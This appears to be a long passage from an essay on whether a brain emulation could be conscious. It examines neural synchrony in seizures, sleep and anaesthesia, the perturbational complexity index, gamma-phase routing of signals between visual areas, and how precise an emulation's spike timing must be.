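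Generalized seizures involve large areas of both hemispheres. In an absence seizure, which is more common in children, the child stops what they are doing and stares blankly. The electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltage at the scalp, shows a sharp peak and a slow wave about three times a second, as large numbers of neurons fire and then fall silent together. A tonic-clonic seizure begins with a tonic phase, in which the muscles stiffen and neurons fire far more than usual. In the clonic phase that follows, the limbs jerk while millions of neurons alternate between strong bursts and silence. Tononi and Koch find the tonic phase especially informative because people lose consciousness while their neurons are extremely active and synchronous, so inactivity can't explain the loss.

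In deep sleep, levels of acetylcholine and other wake-promoting chemicals fall, and cortical neurons start to alternate between two states. They fire at waking rates for around a second, often with a gamma rhythm (the "up" state), then all stop for a tenth of a second or more (the "down" state). The longer they have been active, the more likely they are to stop, because potassium currents build up and synapses weaken with use. Nearly every cortical neuron takes part, and connections within the cortex keep them in step, which produces the large slow waves of the sleeping EEG. People woken from this sleep early in the night often say they were experiencing nothing.

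Most anaesthetics strengthen inhibition or make neurons harder to excite. As the dose rises, people lose consciousness rather abruptly. With propofol, a common anaesthetic, slow brain waves increase suddenly at about the same moment.

Neurons can be synchronous just because they are silent at the same times. Suppose two neurons are active during the same 80% of the time and fire independently within it. Their spikes then coincide 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as often as expected from their average rates. If a seizure confines both neurons' firing to the same quarter of each cycle, the ratio rises to 4. These ratios are the same whether coincidences are counted in 2 ms or 10 ms windows, even though nothing is coordinating the spikes to the millisecond. An emulation having a seizure would therefore score highly on a test that counts coincidences.

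### Gamma without consciousness

Gamma rhythms also occur in these states, which weakens the reply that one or three cycles a second is the wrong frequency to count against the 40 Hz proposals. Gamma appears in the up states of sleep, and Tononi and Koch cite experiments from 2005 in which gamma synchrony increased when anaesthetized rats lost the reflex that turns them upright, which corresponds roughly to losing consciousness in people. They also note that human studies had given inconsistent results.

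Recordings from cats suggest that gamma can persist while its organization changes. Castro-Zaballa, González and colleagues (2026), in *State-dependent top-down and bottom-up processes in gamma-band (~40 Hz) oscillations*, placed electrodes in seven cortical areas and the thalamus of six cats. When the cats were quietly awake, gamma strength tended to change in the prefrontal cortex before it changed in areas further back. During sleep, gamma was weaker but still present, and neither the front-to-back nor the back-to-front direction predominated. Clicks and excerpts from Handel's "Hallelujah" increased gamma power and coherence after about half a second in waking cats, but not in sleeping cats.

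Gamma's preferred direction of flow also disappeared in REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the stage in which people have their most vivid dreams. If cats dream too, consciousness doesn't require one.

### Long-distance synchrony in temporal lobe seizures

Another possible reply is that the synchrony in unconscious brains is too local. Singer, for example, has proposed that only widespread gamma synchrony is associated with consciousness. Temporal lobe seizures are a useful test because they start in one region and people lose awareness in only some of them.

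*Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* cites several studies with electrodes inside the brain in which loss of consciousness during temporal or parietal lobe seizures accompanied a widespread increase in synchrony. *Consciousness alteration in focal epilepsy is related to loss of signal complexity* (El Youssef, Jegou and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier studies which found that the more synchronous the thalamus and cortex became, the more consciousness was altered. Some of the excess synchrony was in the beta and gamma bands.

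El Youssef and colleagues measured the permutation entropy of brain signals during 36 seizures in 16 patients. Permutation entropy measures how varied the order of successive voltages is. Three readings can come in six orders, such as lowest, middle, highest. An irregular signal produces all six about equally often, while a smooth wave has lower entropy because it mostly produces two, steadily rising and steadily falling. In the nine seizures with preserved awareness, entropy fell mainly in the temporal lobe. In the 20 with profound loss of awareness, it fell across both hemispheres, including the association areas that combine information from several senses. A single threshold separated the two groups perfectly, but the researchers had chosen it using the same seizures.

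These patients may instead lose awareness because the seizure suppresses the brain's arousal systems, so that the frontal and parietal cortex falls into slow waves of 1 to 2 Hz, as in deep sleep. *Slow and fast cortical cholinergic arousal is reduced in a mouse model* describes evidence for this explanation. Low entropy fits it too, since slow waves are regular.

If a brain has widespread synchrony but no consciousness, then widespread synchrony isn't sufficient for consciousness, whichever explanation of the loss is right. The stronger claim that excess synchrony *removes* consciousness does depend on the explanation, and the seizure recordings alone don't establish that claim.

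### The right pattern of synchrony

A better reply is that synchrony can tag objects only if the neurons for different objects fire at different moments. In a seizure they all fire at once, so synchrony can't distinguish one object from another. The theory always required groups of neurons to stay separate as well as synchronise internally. Tononi and Koch are therefore a little unfair to it when they argue that hypersynchrony should produce maximal binding, and so a more vivid experience if synchrony is what makes perception conscious.

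But on that reply, synchrony is not sufficient by itself, because different groups must also remain distinct. The dynamic core hypothesis includes much the same requirement, which it calls differentiation. Even selective gamma synchrony may not be enough. Most of the cats in the 1989 experiments with moving bars, the founding evidence for the 40 Hz proposals, were under light anaesthesia. If they were unconscious, those experiments are also evidence that selective gamma synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness. Defenders could still require the synchrony to extend across the whole brain, and nobody has clearly demonstrated that in an unconscious animal.

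The argument also assumes that people in these states are unconscious, rather than just unresponsive or unable to remember. This assumption is safe for most seizures and deep anaesthesia, but there are exceptions. Some children can keep tapping or counting during an absence seizure. People report some experience after more than a third of awakenings from non-REM sleep, which includes deep sleep. People given ketamine may not respond at all, yet later describe long, vivid dreams.

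Slow, synchronous activity doesn't guarantee unconsciousness either. Neurologists have recorded large, persistent slow waves on both sides of the brain in a few awake, conscious patients with prolonged non-convulsive seizures. The waves may have spared some cortical areas. Similarly, the back of the cortex has often been more active just before people wake from deep sleep and report visual dreams, while slow waves continued elsewhere, so an average over the whole brain can miss the areas that matter for consciousness.

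### The perturbational complexity index

Measuring synchrony in an unstimulated brain is therefore a poor way to tell whether it is conscious. Marcello Massimini, Tononi and their colleagues instead stimulated the brain and observed its response. In awake people, a magnetic pulse set off about 300 ms of changing activity. In deep sleep, the response to a pulse at the side of the head stayed near the site of stimulation and ended within 150 ms, while each pulse over the middle of the parietal cortex triggered much the same slow wave across most of the cortex. This could happen even when there had been no slow waves in the preceding seconds, so stimulation revealed a tendency to produce them that the EEG alone did not show.

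*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, 2013) quantified these observations with the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which is calculated in three stages.

1. **Stimulate.** Apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex, and repeat it about 150 times.
2. **Record.** Average the EEG responses over the first 300 ms, estimate where in the cortex they came from, and make a grid with a row for each location and a column for each moment. Enter 1 where the pulse caused statistically significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
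3. **Compress.** Count how many distinct patterns a standard compression method (Lempel–Ziv) needs to describe the grid.

The index is then

PCI = *c* log₂*L* / (*LH*),

where *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the grid, and *H* is the entropy per entry, calculated from the proportion of ones. Dividing by *H* allows for the fact that a grid with few ones is easier to compress. A large random grid scores about 1, and a completely uniform response scores close to 0.

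Suppose the grid has 1,000 locations and 300 moments. If every location switches on at 50 ms and off at 250 ms, one row and an instruction to copy it 999 times describe all 300,000 entries, so the index is very low even though the activity is widespread. A response confined to a few neighbouring locations also compresses well, because nearly all the rows are empty. The index is high only if the pulse affects many areas and they respond differently. Random background activity doesn't raise it much, because activity unrelated to the pulse mostly averages out.

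One volunteer's results show both ways of scoring low. A pulse of 90 volts per metre gave an index of 0.51 when the volunteer was awake. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and an index of 0.21. A stronger pulse of 160 volts per metre then activated much of the cortex in a slow wave, but raised the index only to 0.23.

Casali's team obtained these ranges:

| Condition | PCI |
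|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Locked-in syndrome (conscious but almost completely paralysed) | 0.51–0.62 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
| Intermediate propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state (awake but apparently unaware) | 0.19–0.31 |

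One person also scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* notes that researchers generally take scores below the usual cutoff of 0.31 to indicate unconsciousness.

Later work has largely confirmed the index's value in the clinic. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* describes a study of 38 minimally conscious and 43 vegetative patients in which the index detected 94% of the minimally conscious group. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports 92% in an independent sample. Four of the 11 vegetative patients in that sample also scored above the cutoff, as did nine of the 43 in the larger study. These patients may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the index may have been wrong, and we can't tell which from their behaviour.

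The vegetative patients who score low often have their eyes open, so the index isn't simply detecting sleep. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) links the patients' low complexity to brief silences in the cortex, similar to the down states of deep sleep.

This evidence is weakest for seizures. When *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* came out in 2013, nobody had data on how the brain responds to such pulses during a seizure that causes loss of consciousness. The expectation that the response would be stereotyped rests partly on computer simulations, cited by Tononi and Koch, in which very high and nearly synchronous activity left a network with far fewer possible states.

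### What this leaves of the synchrony requirement

These states show that synchrony is not sufficient for consciousness, since the brain is highly synchronous during a seizure but unconscious. They don't refute the claim that synchrony is necessary, because that would take a conscious brain without it. In 2008, Tononi and Koch summarised the position as "synchrony without consciousness, though perhaps not consciousness without synchrony", and added that this applied at least to mammalian brains.

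Tononi and Koch also suggest that synchrony inevitably accompanies neural activity in a brain with so many connections. If so, every conscious mammal would have synchrony even if consciousness did not depend on it. The absence of conscious mammals without synchrony would then be little evidence about whether an emulation needs it to be conscious, since an emulation's builder can remove the synchrony and keep other things the same.

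REM sleep in cats may come close to a counterexample. Castro-Zaballa and colleagues mention that gamma coherence between cortical areas is absent in that state. If cats dream, they have experiences without long-distance gamma coherence. But cats can't report whether they dream, and smaller groups of neurons can fire together even when field coherence is absent. Llinás and Ribary also reported in 1993 that 40 Hz activity continues in dreaming people.

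Tononi and Koch use very simple experiences to make a different objection to the claim that consciousness requires synchrony. Seeing pure darkness or pure blue, or hearing a loud sound that briefly fills the mind, doesn't seem to involve separate features that synchrony would have to join. Strong activity in the relevant neurons should be enough. They add that an experience depends on which neurons are silent as well as which are active, and silent neurons have no spikes to synchronize.

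The first point is not decisive, because even seeing a field of pure blue might need binding. The field covers an area, and the person sees its left and right sides as parts of one expanse. The objection also applies only to synchrony as a tag. If neurons need synchronized input to activate the next stage at all, even the experience of blue could depend on synchrony. But if the objection is right, a rate-coded emulation could have simple experiences while failing to bind complex ones, and the simple experiences might be enough to give it moral status.

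### Excess synchrony in an emulation

An emulation can fail by having too much synchrony as well as too little. Too much could result from weak inhibition, overly strong excitation, or giving every neuron the same threshold and delay, as the simplest fly model does. Coarse time steps can also create synchrony that the original brain lacked. The signs are uniform activity across areas that should behave differently, and nearly the same response to a simulated pulse wherever it is applied.

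A builder can imitate the PCI procedure by injecting a brief current into a small patch of simulated cortex. Several sites and strengths are worth trying, because in the sleeping volunteer a weak pulse produced a local response and a strong one produced a global wave. A brain on the verge of producing slow waves can look normal, so watching for spontaneous ones isn't enough.

Running the emulation twice from the same saved state, with and without the pulse, and compressing the difference would give a misleadingly high score in many spiking networks. A single extra spike can change the timing of later ones until the two runs have little in common and their difference looks random. Averaging over many starting states, as the experimenters average over many pulses, removes most of this effect.

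The cutoff of 0.31 doesn't automatically apply to an emulation either, because it is meant for human EEG processed in a particular way. The builder would have to simulate the electrodes too, or compare the emulation with recordings from the original brain. A low score from an emulation of a healthy, waking person would strongly suggest a fault. The fault might be correctable, just as a patient can recover from a seizure, so it would be rash to treat the emulation as permanently unconscious.

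A normal score would show much less about spike timing. The index is calculated from fields that sum the activity of many neurons, and much of the response is slower than gamma. Independent errors of 3 ms in every spike would separate most coincident spikes but, by the formula used earlier for a rhythm, leave 98% of a 10 Hz component. A mean-field model with fast equations might also score normally without any spikes. A plain rate model that averages over 100 ms would be less likely to score normally, because Casali's team found that conscious and unconscious responses diverge fastest between 50 and 150 ms after the pulse.

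## Deciding whether a switch can replace oscillatory routing

If synchrony matters to consciousness only through its effects, a builder could leave it out and program the effects directly. The best-tested candidate is routing, in which a brain area responds to some inputs and ignores others that arrive over equally good connections. A software switch could do this without any rhythm.

### Communication through coherence

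Neurons in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, receive signals from V2, an earlier area, and have larger receptive fields than V2 neurons. One V4 neuron may therefore receive signals about two objects at once. When a monkey attends to one object, the neuron responds much as if the other were absent. Attention can move several times a second, too fast for the wiring to change, so something else must make some connections temporarily more effective than others.

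Pascal Fries, who led the rivalry experiment on squinting cats, proposed in *A mechanism for cognitive dynamics* (2005) that the phase of the gamma rhythm does this. He called the idea communication through coherence and developed it in *Rhythms for Cognition* (2015). It works as follows:

1. In each gamma cycle, the receiving neurons are easy to excite for a short time. Inhibition then makes them hard to excite for the longer remainder of the cycle.
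2. The sending neurons also fire rhythmically, so their spikes arrive in volleys.
3. A volley that arrives during the excitable period makes the receiving neurons fire before inhibition returns.
4. A volley that arrives at another phase meets inhibition and has little effect.
5. Attention makes the gamma rhythm of the neurons representing the attended object stronger and slightly faster. Their volleys then entrain the receiving neurons, pulling the receivers' excitable periods into line with the volleys and shutting out competing input.

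A simple calculation shows how much difference phase can make. Suppose the input's firing rate is *r*[1 + *m* cos(*ωt*)] and the receiver multiplies it by a gain of *g*[1 + *k* cos(*ωt* + *φ*)]. Here *ω* sets the frequency, *m* and *k* measure the strength of the two rhythms from 0 to 1, and *φ* is the phase difference. Over whole cycles, the average input that gets through is

*rg*[1 + (*mk*/2) cos *φ*].

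With both rhythms at full strength, the best phase lets through three times as much as the worst (1.5 versus 0.5). With both at half strength, the best phase lets through only about 29% more than the worst. Sharper volleys and shorter excitable periods would increase the contrast, but phase can't route much if either rhythm is weak.

### The V2 stimulation experiment

Most of the early evidence for this idea was correlational. Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025), in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*, tested it by adding spikes to the brains of two macaque monkeys. The monkeys watched several gradually changing shapes and had to release a lever when one particular shape returned to its original form. Two of the shapes lay within the receptive field of the V4 neurons under study, so they competed for the same neurons.

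In two thirds of the trials, the researchers gave V2 a single weak electrical pulse at a random moment in the second half of each one-second change of shape. Each pulse made a few V2 neurons fire together once, and the resulting input reached V4 about 9 ms later. Because the pulses came at random times, the extra spikes arrived at random phases of V4's gamma rhythm. This randomization allows a causal conclusion about the effect of phase that recordings of natural activity wouldn't support.

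The pulses raised the median proportion of missed responses from 6.7% to 11.0% in one monkey and from 4.3% to 6.9% in the other. For the sessions in which pulses had increased misses, the researchers then compared arrival phases:

| When the extra spikes reached V4 | Missed responses |
|---|---|
| Most effective quarter of the gamma cycle | 31.9% |
| Least effective quarter | 15% |
| No pulse | 12.5% |

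The difference between 15% and 12.5% was not statistically significant. Reaction times followed the same pattern. Spikes arriving in the effective part of the cycle delayed correct responses by about 45 ms in one monkey and 70 ms in the other, while those arriving in the ineffective part had no significant effect.

The V4 neurons responded with a brief burst of firing 10 to 15 ms after the pulse, but only if their rhythm was between 75 degrees before peak excitability and 15 degrees after it. This range is about a quarter of a cycle, which lasts 3.4 ms at the monkeys' average gamma frequency of 73.5 Hz, about 6 ms at 40 Hz, and about 3 ms at 80 Hz.

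The extra firing in V4 probably caused the slower responses. When a well-timed pulse was followed by above-average firing, reaction times rose by a median of 56 ms compared with similar trials without a pulse. They hardly changed when an equally well-timed pulse didn't raise firing. The pulses didn't shift the monkeys' gaze. They were just as disruptive when the stimulated V2 neurons were responding to a shape the monkey was ignoring, so the disruption probably didn't occur within V2.

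This is strong evidence that the phase at which spikes arrive affects both neurons and behaviour. But the 90-degree window is approximate. The researchers smoothed their data across phases, which widens a narrow peak, and they could have missed weak responses outside the window. They also analysed only sites with a clear gamma response, at moments when gamma power was above the median for the surrounding recording. Phase probably matters less when the rhythm is weaker, as the calculation above suggests.

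An emulation that routes signals by phase would need to deliver its volleys within this window. A volley aimed at the centre can stray by about 3 ms at 40 Hz, or 1.7 ms at 73.5 Hz. Errors shared by a whole pathway matter here, as they do for phase locking between areas. At 73.5 Hz, a 6.8 ms error in the pathway's delay shifts its volleys by half a cycle. If the volleys entrain the receiver, its rhythm may adjust to a constant error, but can't adjust in the same way to a delay that varies unpredictably between volleys.

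The pulse experiment showed that V4 is more receptive to an artificial volley at some phases than others. It didn't show that attention works by aligning phases, and the brain might select the attended object in another way. A conference abstract from the same laboratory, Drebitz (2026), *Gamma-phase relations between neurons determine the effectiveness of information routing*, provides some evidence on natural signals. In recordings from two layers of the primary visual cortex, more information about the stimulus passed between the layers during sustained periods of good phase alignment, and much less passed when the phase relation was stable but unfavourable. Coherence alone therefore doesn't ensure communication, because two areas can be perfectly coherent at a phase that blocks it. These findings are correlational, so they are weaker evidence of causation than the pulse results.

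### Coherence as a by-product of transmission

Attention increases gamma coherence between visual areas in monkeys. Schneider, Broggini and colleagues (2021), in *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication*, explain such coherence as a result of communication between areas, although the attention finding looks like direct support for Fries's idea that coherence enables communication. When neurons in a sending area fire, they produce synaptic currents in their own area and in the areas they project to. An electrode in the receiving area therefore picks up a partial copy of the sender's signal, and the two recordings are coherent even if the receiving neurons don't fire in time with the sender's rhythm. Schneider and colleagues found that changes in the strength of the sender's rhythm could explain prominent changes in coherence between the frontal and parietal cortex, and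 between the thalamus and the visual cortex. Their experiments with light-activated neurons also suggested that coherence comes mainly from incoming synaptic currents, not entrained spikes.

Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* (2022) compares this to someone calling across a street. The sounds on both sides of the street then match, whether or not anyone on the far side understands the call or hears it over a passing truck.

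Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), in *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, give a formula for the simplest case. If a sender's signal simply adds to a receiver's own activity, their coherence at a given frequency is

*C*² = *w*²*α* / (1 + *w*²*α*),

where *w* is the strength of the connection and *α* is the sender's power at that frequency divided by the power of the receiver's own activity.

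Suppose *w*² is 0.1 and the sender's rhythm has a power of 1. If the receiver's own activity also has a power of 1 at that frequency, *α* is 1 and the coherence is 0.09. If attention then raises the sender's frequency slightly, to one where the receiver's own power is only 0.2, *α* rises to 5 and the coherence to 0.33. Coherence more than triples, even though the signal that crosses the connection has a power of 0.1 in both cases.

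Recordings from monkeys fit this example fairly well, because attention raises the gamma frequency in V1 without an obvious change in its power. Dowdall and colleagues reproduced the observed rise in coherence with a receiver that sums its inputs over time, but not with one that resonates, meaning that it responds most strongly at its preferred frequency. This is a problem for a related model in Hahn, Bujan and colleagues (2014), *Communication through Resonance in Spiking Neuronal Networks*, in which resonance amplifies weak synchronous signals until they can cross weak connections, and coherence emerges as the signals spread.

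The by-product account and the V2 experiment are compatible. Schneider and colleagues explain why the fields of two areas are coherent, whereas Drebitz and colleagues measured how the effect of an incoming spike varies with phase. V4 could be more receptive at some phases even if most of its measured coherence with V2 is a by-product. Similarly, Greenwood and Ward (2024) suggest in *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* that phase might help route attended signals, while ordinary transmission produces coherence elsewhere. They point out that Schneider and colleagues' experiments did not manipulate attention.

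*Principles of large-scale neural interactions* (Vinck, Uran and colleagues, 2023) describes major challenges for communication through coherence and presents resonance and non-linear integration as viable alternatives. *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* (Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues, 2026) attributes the continued lack of consensus to a shortage of empirical tests, particularly across the whole brain.

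### How well phase could route signals

Even if the brain routes signals by phase, the method has limits. Akam and Kullmann measured these limits in a model in *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals* (2012). Several networks of 10,000 simulated neurons each represented the orientation of a different stimulus and sent their spikes to one receiver. The receiver's gain oscillated in step with the target network. They optimized that gain, summed the receiver's output over 100 ms, and tested how accurately they could read the target's orientation from it.

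The method worked well when the other networks, the distractors, fired without a rhythm or oscillated at clearly different frequencies. It worked badly when they oscillated in the same frequency band as the target with no fixed phase relation to it. In that case, at an average of 10 spikes per second per neuron, the output contained about 28 times less Fisher information about the target (a measure that is higher when estimates are more precise) than with non-rhythmic distractors.

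The distractors interfere because they drift in and out of phase with the receiver. With full-strength rhythms in the simple formula above, a distractor that stays at one random phase for a 100 ms window reaches the receiver at anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times its average strength, with a standard deviation of about 35% of that average. Averaging over many windows removes this variation, but a brain that has to act within 100 ms doesn't have time to do that.

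The phase of a real distractor may drift this slowly. Akam and Kullmann cite recordings in which the gamma rhythm of V1 neurons responding to the attended object was only about 4% faster than that of their neighbours. At 60 Hz, a 4% difference shifts the relative phase by about 86 degrees in 100 ms, so an ignored object could stay at a favourable phase for much of the window. The brain could avoid this if a slower rhythm regularly reset both gamma rhythms so that the attended one always came first, but the recordings did not establish that this happens.

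The model also needed strong rhythms and enough time. Raising the target's synchronization from 0.1 to 0.5, on a scale where 1 means every spike falls at the same phase, increased the information 26-fold. Accuracy fell sharply if the receiver added up its output over less than about two cycles (50 ms at 40 Hz).

Akam and Kullmann concluded that a change in coherence alone, without a change in frequency, strength or typical phase, is "more likely to be a consequence rather than a cause" of changed communication. This agrees with Schneider and colleagues about coherence but still allows for more organized phase routing. Akam and Kullmann tested only receivers that multiply their input by a varying gain, plus a few non-linear variants, so a biological circuit that works differently might do better.

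### Specifying the switch

A programmed switch would replace the oscillating gain with an explicit weight for each stream of input:

total input = Σ *aᵢwᵢxᵢ*.

Here *xᵢ* is the activity in stream *i*, *wᵢ* is the ordinary strength of its connection, and *aᵢ* is a weight set by attention. If two streams are equally active and equally well connected, attention weights of 1 and 0.1 make the attended stream's input ten times as strong as the other's. The formula needs only firing rates, so a rate-coded emulation can use it. An event-abstracted emulation could use the attention weights to scale the effect of each message.

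If *aᵢ* is set to 1 + (*mk*/2) cos *φ*, the switch gives exactly the same average input as phase routing with the two simple rhythms. Neuroscientists use similar weights in normalization models, which divide a neuron's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. Drebitz and colleagues note that these models often need large, rapidly changing weights to account for attention, and that arrival phase could supply them. On that view, gamma is the mechanism that produces the weighting the switch describes.

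An emulation that used the switch alone would still differ from the brain in several respects:

| Property | Does the switch reproduce it? | What the programmer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of one stream | Yes | A rule for choosing the stream |
| Gain | Yes | Suitable weights |
| Dependence on arrival phase | No | A phase for the receiver and arrival times for the input |
| Interference between streams | No | Fluctuations in the weights |
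| Switching speed | No, it can switch at once | A realistic delay |
| Effects of stimulation | Only on average | Phase and arrival times again |
| Plasticity that depends on spike timing | No | Spike times, or a separate learning rule |

The rule for choosing a stream could be hard to write. In Greenwood and Ward's model, streams compete within the reticular nucleus of the thalamus, which blocks a 10 Hz rhythm from reaching the cortical neurons for unselected objects. Signals from higher areas usually decide the competition, but a sudden bright flash can override them. The rule would have to produce the same outcomes from the emulation's own activity, because weights copied from recordings of the original brain would work only for scenes that brain had already seen.

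A plain switch would not reproduce the results of the V2 experiment if it were repeated on the emulation. With a constant weight, an extra volley would have the same effect at every phase, so the emulated monkey's miss rate would not vary with phase between 15% and 31.9%, as the real monkey's did. The programmer could fix this by making the weight rise and fall with the receiver's phase, but would then have to model how that phase changes.

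*Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* (Lewis, Ni and colleagues, 2021) shows how complicated that behaviour is. The experimenters used light to excite neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. Steady light produced a gamma rhythm, and slowly changing light moved its frequency between about 30 and 70 Hz. The frequency also depended on whether the light was getting brighter or dimmer, so a formula based only on the present input would be wrong. When the light flickered randomly, the neurons preferentially transmitted the parts of the flicker that matched their own rhythm. A switch that reproduced all this would be a model of the oscillation.

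Such a model doesn't need to contain spikes. Greenwood and Ward describe a rate model that reproduced phase effects another team had found in a spiking network. *Phase-locking patterns underlying effective communication in exact firing rate models* (Reyner-Parra and Huguet, 2022) likewise uses equations for a population's average activity to study volleys arriving at different phases. But these models still include the rhythm, so they aren't evidence that a rate model without it would be adequate.

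The other differences might not show up in ordinary behaviour. A constant weight removes the variation that drifting distractors would cause, so the emulation might be less distractible than the original person. The switch could also act too quickly. If Akam and Kullmann's limit of two cycles applies to the brain, routing takes at least 27 ms to work reliably at 73.5 Hz, and longer at lower frequencies. Buehlmann and Deco (2010), in *Optimal Information Transfer in the Cortex through Synchronization*, found in a spiking model that information began to pass between two groups of neurons sooner when their gamma synchronization was stronger. If the same happens in the brain, a weight that changes only the strength of a signal would not reproduce it.

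Drebitz and colleagues point out that a visual prosthesis, which feeds signals directly into the brain, should deliver them at effective phases of the brain's oscillations. An engineer who tested a prosthesis on an emulation with a plain switch could wrongly conclude that the timing didn't matter.

Learning is probably the most serious omission. Many synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of the two neurons they connect fires first, often by only a few milliseconds. Akam and Kullmann note that oscillations can also vary how readily synapses change, so a receiver could learn mainly from inputs that arrive at the right phase. A switch could reproduce the brain's current responses while changing the wrong synapses, and the emulation would gradually become a different person. Neither a short behavioural test nor any test of an emulation with fixed synapses would detect this.

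### The verdict on each reading

If synchrony helps to cause consciousness, a switch can replace it only if the switch preserves the effects that consciousness depends on. Those effects may go beyond selection and average gain, and synchrony may do more than route signals between areas. In the jitter simulations by Edelman's group, synchrony within about 4 ms changed neurons' firing rates and selectivity. A switch on the pathway from V2 to V4 would not reproduce such changes elsewhere in the cortex. A builder would need replacements at many points, with rules that still worked in unfamiliar situations. A plain switch is therefore a poor basis for a faithful copy of a particular person, but using one would not be a reason to conclude that the copy has no experience.

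Under the causal reading, the by-product account makes the builder's task easier. If some coherence between areas is only a by-product of communication, an emulation doesn't need to reproduce it. Unexpectedly low coherence would still be worth investigating in an emulation that simulates the brain's fields, because it could indicate weak connections or a weak rhythm.

On the constitutive reading, even a switch that reproduced every effect in the table would not be enough for consciousness. None of these experiments supports that reading over the causal one. Drebitz and colleagues showed that phase matters by measuring spikes, misses and reaction times, all of which a perfect replacement would reproduce. The constitutive reading is especially hard to defend when coherence is only a by-product of communication. Someone who lost that coherence but kept the communication would go on reporting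 everything they saw, for the same reasons as before. Defenders would have to say that this person's experience had gone even though their behaviour and reports had not changed. That claim is consistent, but it would need an independent argument to be believable.

On either reading, drawing a conclusion about consciousness from these experiments requires a further premise. The monkeys were attending to a shape and responding to it, and a monkey that missed a response may have seen the shape but recognized it too late. Lewis and colleagues found that gamma rhythms favoured matching input in cats under general anaesthesia, so this kind of selective transmission is presumably not sufficient for consciousness.

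Greenwood and Ward come closest to supplying the premise when they suggest that phase routing might handle attended signals, while ordinary transmission handles those that are unattended or never reach consciousness. However, they measure signal strength and coherence in their model, not awareness. Global neuronal workspace theory gives routing a clearer role, because routing could determine which information the brain broadcasts. But a switch that let through the same information would fill that role too. Ruling out the switch would require evidence that experience depends on the use of phase itself, which none of these experiments tested.

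## Setting a precision limit from the brain's own variability

A builder who reproduces spikes, instead of programming their effects, has to decide how accurate their timing must be. The brain's own variability suggests a limit. Suppose the same thing happens to a person twice, and one of their neurons spikes a millisecond earlier or later the second time. If the person is conscious both times, a millisecond of error of that kind can't determine whether an emulation is conscious, so the emulation's spike timing doesn't need to be more precise than the brain's.

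An emulation doesn't have to reproduce spike times more precisely than the brain itself repeats them, even if synchrony is part of what consciousness is. The brain never repeats its spike times exactly, so a theory that required particular spike times would imply that a person who was conscious on Monday might not be on Tuesday. This variability sets an upper limit on the precision we can reasonably demand, but consciousness may need less precision than the brain has.

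### Which errors the principle excuses

Natural variation of 1 ms in a brain's spike times doesn't make a consistent error of 1 ms acceptable in an emulation, because the variation averages out over many spikes and the consistent error doesn't. A larger consistent error can reverse the usual firing order. Suppose neuron A normally fires 2 ms before neuron B, and each spike time varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 ms. B then fires first about 8% of the time. If an emulation makes A fire 3 ms late every time, B fires first about 76% of the time. A synapse that strengthens when A leads would now mostly weaken, and the damage would build up from day to day.

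The precision limit also depends on whether neurons vary together. Suppose a group of neurons always fires at the same phase of a 40 Hz rhythm, but the rhythm starts at a random point relative to the stimulus. Measured from the stimulus, each neuron's spikes scatter over 25 ms, with a standard deviation of about 7 ms, but the neurons may still fire within a millisecond of each other. If a builder mistook the 7 ms for the brain's imprecision and gave every neuron an independent error of that size, the rhythm would fall to about a fifth of its strength.

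Finally, errors add to whatever noise the emulation already simulates. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 1 ms of biological noise and 1 ms of computing error make 1.4 ms. To keep the total within 10% of the brain's own scatter, a builder needs

√(σ²brain + σ²error) ≤ 1.1 σbrain, which gives σerror ≤ 0.46 σbrain.

A narrower version of the principle still holds. An emulation's spike timing may vary as much as the brain's does, provided that it varies in the same way and that the total variation includes the emulation's own errors.

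### How precisely a cortical neuron fires

The standard measurement of spike-timing variability comes from slices of rat cortex. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, blocked the synapses with drugs and injected the same current into a neuron about 25 times. With a steady 0.9-second current, the standard deviation of spike times across trials grew from 0.62 ms for the first spike to 31 ms for the last. When the current fluctuated rapidly, as real synaptic input does, every cell could fire nearly all its spikes in clusters with a standard deviation below 1 ms, and this precision lasted for the whole trial.

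Under a steady current, each spike's timing depends on the one before, so small errors in the intervals between spikes add up. In a cell firing 14 times a second, independent errors of 9 ms in each interval would be enough to explain the result, because over 12 intervals they add up to 9 × √12 ≈ 31 ms. But a sharp rise in the input sets off a spike at nearly the same moment whatever the earlier errors were. *Reliability of spike timing is a general property of spiking model neurons*, a modelling paper from 2003, starts from the same contrast between steady and varying input.

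A rough formula covers both cases:

timing error ≈ voltage noise / speed at which the voltage rises through the threshold.

If a neuron's voltage rises at 1 mV per millisecond, noise of 0.5 mV causes a spike timing error of 0.5 ms. If the voltage rises at 0.05 mV per millisecond, the same noise causes an error of 10 ms, so no single number describes a neuron's precision. Mainen and Sejnowski found a precision of 1 to 2 ms for most of their fluctuating currents, and precision fell as the fluctuations became slower.

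Occasionally a spike also disappeared or shifted by tens of milliseconds. The standard deviation within a cluster excludes these cases, so an emulation can match it and still drop too many or too few spikes.

Neurons fire much more irregularly in a living brain than in a slice. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) compared the two and presented evidence that the spike-generating mechanism is not noisy in the living brain either. If so, most of the irregularity must come from the neurons' input.

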